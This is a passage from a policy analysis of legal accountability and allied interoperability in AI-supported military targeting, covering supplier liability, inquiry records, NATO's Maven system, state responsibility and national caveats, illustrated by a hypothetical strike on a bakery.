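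Davidovic's data-fusing agent is the hardest case for the reply, because no person chose how much weight to give the patch of blue. But somebody chose to field an agent whose reasoning nobody could check in time. Reasonable people can disagree about whether blame for that general decision extends to one particular death. There is much less doubt about Minab, where, according to the published accounts, people failed to correct a database and bypassed warnings. With so many people involved, the more likely injustice is that whoever signed last gets all the blame.

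### What suppliers owe

The ICC can try only human beings, so a software company can't be a defendant there, though its employees can. In Britain, the Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it an offence for anyone to aid or abet a grave breach of the conventions. Sari and Evans warn that people who supply AI to British forces could become liable if it helps a commander launch a disproportionate attack. Scharf and Bazzy go much further and would treat some developers as commanders themselves. That is a very broad use of the word "commander", since a programmer can't give military officers orders or punish anyone for disobeying them.

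Lawsuits over defective products face different obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. This test suits a helicopter door, but it is less clear how it would apply to a model that learned its own rules from data. If the model learned that rooftop antennas suggest command posts, nobody wrote that rule into a specification.

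Foreign victims face even greater legal obstacles. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, reasoning that American law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people the military targets in authorised combat.

The contract between ministry and supplier may therefore matter more than any lawsuit. For example, Palantir denied fault after Minab, and whether that denial holds up depends partly on what the Pentagon had asked it to build. A contract can require the supplier to flag outdated records, report error rates for each setting and type of terrain, disclose newly discovered faults, and keep old versions of the software for investigators.

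Sari and Evans think the British ministry is partly wrong to tell developers in its guidance to get their own legal advice. Most British AI companies are small, many have no lawyers on staff, and no company can decide what Britain's obligations are. The ministry has to work those out and turn them into performance requirements before companies have spent their money. Otherwise it may find a legal problem in a finished product and face either an expensive redesign or pressure to interpret the law generously. Service lawyers could help early on, but they have no mandate to advise start-ups, which need that help most.

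### What an inquiry would need to see

An investigator would have to recover the program as it was that night to tell the three versions of the bakery strike apart. Scharf and Bazzy warn that this may be difficult if the system has changed since. The army therefore has to save the program's version and cut-off, as well as the data as they stood at the time, including database entries that somebody later corrected. An investigator could then run the file again and check, for example, whether the score stays as high without the antenna. A language model may word its answer differently on a second run, so the army must also keep the text that the colonel read.

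The record of what people did has to show how long they spent on each file, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them, and what orders staff had received about pace. Even a perfect log of clicks wouldn't show what the colonel believed. Coco mentions a proposal, borrowed from criminal justice, to make operators explain in full why they accepted a machine's finding. Nobody could write forty such explanations in ten minutes, so the rule would slow reviews down, which is a reason to adopt it. But staff might soon paste the same sentence into every file.

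Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to use a system, but not who was legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had validly authorised the act. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking its authority as it acts. They list testing this design in practice as an open question. An army could get some of the benefit by recording which officer approved each cut-off and each change to it.

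Almost all of this would be secret, often for good reasons. A target file can expose informants and intercepted communications, and the supplier will want to protect its model. So the people with the best access are usually the least independent. A disciplinary inquiry can read everything, but it belongs to the army under investigation. An ICC prosecutor is independent but may have to ask that army's government for the file, and the Rome Statute lets states resist disclosure that would harm their national security.

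*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points to the committees that already oversee intelligence agencies in democracies and can read classified material. Such a committee could examine the log in private and tell the public whether a warning appeared and whether anyone dismissed it. It couldn't convict the colonel or compensate the families, and it could read only what the software had saved. Before the first strike, armies therefore have to decide what their systems record and how long to keep those records.

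## Can allies with different rules share AI-supported decisions?

When allies carry out a strike together, the officer who approves it may be unable to inspect the software used to nominate the target because only an ally has access to it. Later, a parliamentary committee in one country may find that the records it needs are on another country's servers. Both are problems of interoperability, the ability of allied forces to share information, systems and decisions and to act together.

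At the technical level, one army's computers have to be able to read another's data. NATO's standardisation agreements 4774 and 4778 set a common format for labels that restrict access to data, and a way to bind each label to its data. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version of Maven complies with both agreements.

Allies must also be able to work together legally, although they have different treaties, courts and rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may use force). Each state sets its own ethical limits on what a machine may advise. One government might let software rank people for attack, while another lets it suggest only vehicles. Before NATO had any AI principles, CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that such choices affect how engineers label data and which outcomes they treat as acceptable. An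 ally could then discover during a joint operation that it can't use its partner's system.

Technical progress can make the other two levels harder. When a target file took a day to reach an ally, the ally's lawyers had that day to object to it. If the file arrives faster, they may have less time.

### Which treaties bind which allies

Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands are parties to Additional Protocol I, the Rome Statute and the European Convention on Human Rights. Australia and Canada are parties to the first two, but the third is open only to European states. Türkiye, which has one of NATO's largest armies, is a party only to the European convention, and the United States is a party to none of the three.

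Customary law contains many of the same rules as Additional Protocol I, which narrows the gap between allies that have joined the protocol and those that haven't. But some remaining differences directly affect target lists. The American military's law of war manual treats economic objects that sustain the enemy's war effort as possible military objectives, a view most allies don't share. An American program could therefore nominate an oil terminal, correctly under American rules, because its exports pay for the war, and an Australian crew might have to refuse the mission. The protocol also requires its members to review new weapons, whereas the United States does this under its own policy, which it can change.

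Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can try a Dutch officer for a war crime committed anywhere, but it can generally try an American officer only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction. Two officers who approve the same file can therefore face very different risks of prosecution.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life and lets relatives take a government to court in Strasbourg. The court hasn't settled how far the convention covers air strikes abroad. In 2001 it refused to hear a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because the victims were outside the member states' jurisdiction. In July 2025 it took a broader view and held Russia responsible for attacks on parts of Ukraine that Russian forces didn't control. It isn't clear whether that reasoning would extend to a single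 coalition strike.

The convention can also require an investigation. In 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, ordered American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers, and many civilians died. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Germany had to investigate the strike and had done so adequately. If an ally's program had proposed the tankers as a target, German prosecutors would have needed that ally's logs.

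### Shared principles, and a change of direction in Washington

In August 2021 the United States was the only country that had adopted ethical principles for military AI. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, written for the research centre CSET, Stanley-Lockman (2021) compared the US approach with those of six allies. Based on what each ally had published, she described the views of France and Australia as articulated, Britain and Canada as emerging, and Germany and the Netherlands as nascent. The allies agreed that AI had to comply with existing law, that people should stay central, and that developers should look for ethical risks during design.

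Stanley-Lockman saw few differences but thought they could become serious. Allies might lose the authority to operate alongside one another, and an ally with stricter standards might seem to be leaving others to take the risks.

That October NATO adopted six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the Pentagon's five, with lawfulness added as a separate principle that mentions human rights law. NATO calls them a baseline that doesn't supersede national obligations, so a stricter ally can keep its own rules. But they also allow a state to certify its software through national procedures alone, and they don't specify which targets software may nominate. In October 2022 NATO set up a review board to help apply the principles (NATO, 2022). The priorities in its revised strategy include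 applying the principles and making AI systems more interoperable (NATO, 2024).

The national policies differ in emphasis:

- **Britain:** The defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, includes human-centricity and understanding among its five principles. Guidance from November 2024 turns them into procedures.
- **France:** In 2019 the defence minister at the time, Florence Parly, set out three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command.
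- **The Netherlands:** The government has long supported meaningful human control over weapons. It has also accepted its advisers' view that people can exercise this control in a "wider loop", which includes choosing the target and deciding to use the weapon.
- **Australia:** Defence scientists published a method in 2021 based on responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Stanley-Lockman cautions that the Australian and French texts she studied were not necessarily official policy.

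None of these texts would stop a program from nominating the bakery as a target. Under the British principle of understanding, it would matter whether the colonel knew what 0.91 meant, while the French principle would leave the colonel responsible either way. The Dutch position is closer to the American one than the phrase "meaningful human control" suggests, because both count judgement exercised before an attack.

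The larger difference between allies now concerns how quickly to field AI models and what test evidence to require. If the Pentagon waives tests to field new models quickly, an ally whose own rules require test records may find that none exist. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from a research centre in Tallinn, argues that Washington has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would follow the agreed principles. Calcara (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, lists unpredictable American policy among the barriers to closer cooperation. By late 2026, some of the allies that had been catching up with American principles in 2021 were wondering whether the United States still followed those principles in practice.

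### NATO buys Maven

Meanwhile, the allies' software was becoming more alike. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining what it needed. The system's uses include intelligence fusion and targeting, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO considered no competing supplier and that nine member states were already using Maven.

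NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and also received accreditation for NATO's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* puts the number of users at more than 10,000. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 members have access and that NATO expects to extend the system beyond its operational command.

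Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a news summary, reports that France and Germany opted out of Maven and that France built an alternative called Arcadia. They presumably opted out only for their national forces, since a German general runs the NATO centre that tested Maven in exercises and a French general is vice chief of staff at the headquarters that uses it. A French officer could so work at NATO with software that the French army has declined to buy. The Netherlands was still evaluating Maven in July, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026).

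Much of the European argument is about dependence. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven team, told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns the data and servers and controls every software update. Palantir says it cannot shut the system off, according to Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026). *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reports that European defence ministries are still looking for other suppliers. But *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that German officials fear Arcadia would only replace an American dependency with a French one.

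These concerns about whether NATO could keep fighting if Washington or a supplier withdrew its support are reasonable, but they don't settle whether an ally can find out why a program nominated a particular building as a target. NATO also controls only its own copy of Maven, not any national software an ally used before sending in a target file.

### One target, three states

Suppose state A's program nominates the bakery building with a score of 0.91. State B supplied the radio intercepts and the drone picture of the antenna, and state C will provide the aircraft and crew. B and C belong to all three treaties, and A belongs to none.

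Only B's analysts know how B collected the data, so only they can say how old the picture is, whether the radio traffic came from the building or just from the neighbourhood, and whether anyone ruled out a mobile phone mast. The detailed duties in Article 57 apply to those who plan or decide on an attack. They probably don't apply to an analyst who only sends a picture, but they could apply to an officer from B who sits on the validation board.

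A chose the program and its cut-off, so A's staff have to establish what a score of 0.91 means in this town and check the nomination against other evidence. Customary law requires A to verify its targets even though A hasn't joined the protocol.

Even after A approves the file, C has its own duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, because C's commander decides to send the crew and the crew releases the bomb. C doesn't have to repeat all of A's work if it has the kind of assurance that Sari and Evans describe, but a "validated" stamp would not be enough.

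C may be able to learn very little. A will send the coordinates, the description "command post" and perhaps the score. It may also share the age of each input and the error rates, but it will probably refuse to hand over the model, because the supplier treats it as a trade secret and an enemy could exploit its weaknesses. B's rules can also limit what C learns. States normally share intelligence on the condition that the recipient won't pass it on without permission, so C's crew might attack because of a picture that nobody in C's armed forces is allowed to see.

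C could check A's nominations with its own program, but that helps only if the two programs make different mistakes. At the looser setting in the earlier example, 90 of the 289 nominations A's program made were correct. Suppose C's program also finds 90 per cent of command posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other buildings. If its errors are independent of A's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 correct nominations and only about two of the 199 wrong ones, so about 98 per cent of the confirmed targets will be real. But if C's program uses B's intercepts and looks for the same features as A's, it could confirm all 289. C would still see the two allies' programs agreeing, as in the first case, but only 31 per cent of the confirmed targets would be real.

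Software agents that act for different states would add another difficulty. One state's agent could request pictures from a second state's agent and an aircraft from a third's before any officer has looked at the request. Blycha and colleagues, who write mainly about civilian uses, point out that the risks of individual agents compound when agents work across organisations, and that the chain of command among agents is an open question.

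The Netherlands has been in much the same position as C, though AI was not the issue. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up, and at least 70 civilians died. A Dutch commission of inquiry found in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American information and had too little insight of its own into the target.

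### When does B or C answer for the strike?

If C's crew bombs the bakery, C is directly responsible because the attack is its own act. C can avoid a breach by showing that its mistake was honest and reasonable, but that will be difficult if it never asked how reliable the program was. C would be assisting only if it played a smaller part, such as refuelling A's bomber or lending A an airfield.

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. According to the Commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct. Lawyers disagree about how much this intent requirement adds to the knowledge requirement, and whether deliberately avoiding the facts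 counts as knowing them.

B would therefore probably not be responsible if it sent an accurate picture and had no reason to expect an unlawful attack. Its position would be worse if it knew that the picture showed a phone mast and let A treat it as a military antenna. In an intermediate case, B supplies a constant stream of data and learns from the press that A's staff approve nominations in twenty seconds. B wouldn't know about the bakery, but it would know how A makes such decisions. It is unclear whether this general knowledge is enough under Article 16. The question matters a great deal for AI because a data feed can support thousands of strikes that B never hears about.

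B may have a broader duty under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect" for them. The ICRC says this means states must use their influence to stop violations by their partners. The United States and some other governments reject that reading. If the ICRC is right, B would have to raise its concerns with A even if B was not yet assisting any particular unlawful strike.

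Treaty differences can also reduce B's legal exposure. Suppose A uses B's data to bomb the oil terminal with its own aircraft. If only a treaty that A hasn't joined prohibits the attack, A commits no wrongful act, so B can't be responsible for assisting one. B would have to look to its own law and policy for a reason to withhold the data.

B's analysts are less likely to face individual criminal liability. Under the Rome Statute's ordinary rule on aiding, a person must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and an analyst who sends a picture in good faith does not have that purpose.

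A can't pass all the blame to C either, because A's staff planned the attack and may have failed in their duty to verify the target. Each state is responsible for its own conduct, even when another state is also responsible.

### What allies withheld in 2025 and 2026

Some governments have limited their cooperation for legal reasons. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. Britain reportedly thought American strikes on the boats were unlawful and didn't want to be complicit, though Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, disputed the report. A month earlier, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services had told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States, citing concerns about politicisation and human rights.

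During the Iran war, Spain refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for the attacks, saying the attacks had no basis in international law. Britain stayed out of the opening strikes, then in early March 2026 let American forces use its bases for what it called limited, defensive attacks on Iranian missile sites.

The United States has withheld intelligence too. It paused sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 to press Kyiv to negotiate. In October 2026, Ukrainian officials said it had again stopped sharing some important kinds of intelligence, according to *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (Livingstone, 2026). A *Washington Post* source described an American threat to end all sharing if Ukraine kept striking Russian oil refineries, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing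 if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries*. If this account is accurate, a state in B's position was using its data to influence which targets another state attacked.

These decisions concerned the legality of a campaign or a government's wider policy, and none appears to have been about AI. They cut off a whole subject, base or type of intelligence. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes American allies as reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy. More precise controls might persuade some of them to keep sharing.

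### Caveats and the right to refuse

A national caveat is a limit a state sets on how a coalition may use its forces or data. NATO's Maven can enforce some of these limits automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the team's chief of AI, told SIGNAL Media that a nation can tag an image as "not for targeting", and the software will keep it out of targeting workflows. This takes almost no time, and the nation no longer has to trust every officer in the coalition to remember its conditions.

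But a "not for targeting" tag could hide evidence against a strike. If B's best picture of the bakery shows sacks of flour going in at two in the morning and B has tagged it, the staff deciding whether to bomb the building may never see it. B would do better with a caveat that lets staff use the picture to rule out a target but not to nominate one. The restriction also has to carry over to anything derived from the picture. If a language model summarises B's images in an untagged paragraph, B's data has entered the targeting process anyway.

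Caveats can also damage trust. If C's aircraft may attack only vehicles in open country, other crews will have to fly the more dangerous missions over towns, which could cause the resentment that Stanley-Lockman predicted.

Coalitions also let a national officer, often called a red card holder, refuse targets for that country's forces. C's officer has to review only the targets that C's own aircraft will attack, not every target the AI nominates. If A's program nominates 1,000 targets a day and C flies twelve strikes, C's officer can spend twenty minutes on each file and finish in four hours. A twenty-minute review is tolerable for a building but too slow for a gun that will move in five minutes.

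The Dutch had a red card holder, an officer who could refuse a strike, at the time of the Hawija strike, so the power to refuse is not enough if the officer can't see the evidence. Refusal might not save the bakers either, since A could give the target to another ally. C's officer should therefore have to record the reason for refusing in the shared file, so the next crew knows someone suspected the target was a bakery. A may resent this, particularly if the objection later reaches an investigator.

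### Labels and shared tests

A label on AI-derived intelligence could show which program and version produced it, what inputs the program used, and whether a person has checked the result. C would then know if its own program was repeating A's mistakes. Software could add most of this information automatically, with little delay. NATO's existing labels could carry B's restrictions, but C would also need to know how the intelligence was produced.

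A bare "AI-generated" label could lead some of C's staff to distrust a good warning about civilians. The experiments with Israeli personnel suggest that officers are warier of AI intelligence when it comes with little detail. Error rates and the age of the inputs would be more useful, though A may worry that they reveal what its sensors can do.

Shared testing would give C a better reason to rely on A's program. Staff from all 32 members took part in a 2026 exercise that used NATO's Maven, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes*. The centre's commander said the exercise tested automated scripting and the responses of the opposing force. The exercise provided useful experience with the software, but the public accounts include no figures for how often it mistook civilian buildings for military ones. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility*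 recommends stress-testing AI systems under coalition-like conditions and agreeing on a common glossary, since allies can't compare results if they use the same words to mean different things.

A could protect its secrets by letting C write part of the test. C would supply pictures of towns where it already knows which buildings are military, A would run the program on them, and C would see only the error rates. The test might take weeks, and A would have to repeat it after important updates. NATO could do this for its own Maven because it controls the updates. It would be harder with American national systems if new models arrive every month, and C might have to accept an older version that it has tested. Refusing would also hurt A, because its allies would have to guess how reliable its program is.

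### Agreeing in advance what stays human

Summers wants allied governments to agree now, before they fully integrate AI systems, on which judgements humans should continue to make. He doesn't think Western forces can keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, so he wants them to redesign it and use AI to improve it.

Such an agreement would have to be specific. Wording such as "human judgement over the use of force" would let A, B and C each keep its own interpretation. A more useful rule would bar each state from treating another state's acceptance of civilian deaths as its own. A could then supply the location of the command post and an estimate of two civilian deaths, but C's commander would have to decide whether those deaths were excessive, preferably before seeing A's conclusion. C would also still decide whether a lawful strike was wise. These decisions would add little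 delay to a planned attack. For an urgent one, C could approve in advance only a type of target and a place where it expects no civilians.

NATO's 32 members are unlikely to all agree on this soon, given the direction of American policy. The treaty banning cluster munitions suggests a way around the disagreement. It lets its members fight alongside states that still use the weapons, but a member may not expressly request their use where it controls the choice of munitions. A few allies could similarly set conditions on the use of their own data and aircraft in AI-supported targeting while continuing to serve with the United States.

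GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that the greatest risk is "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO's and the EU's approaches to military AI. Separate conditions could make this worse if allies discovered them only during a crisis. A can also easily bypass a partner that asks too many questions by using its own aircraft. C would then not be responsible for the strike, but it would have no officer present to ask about the flour.
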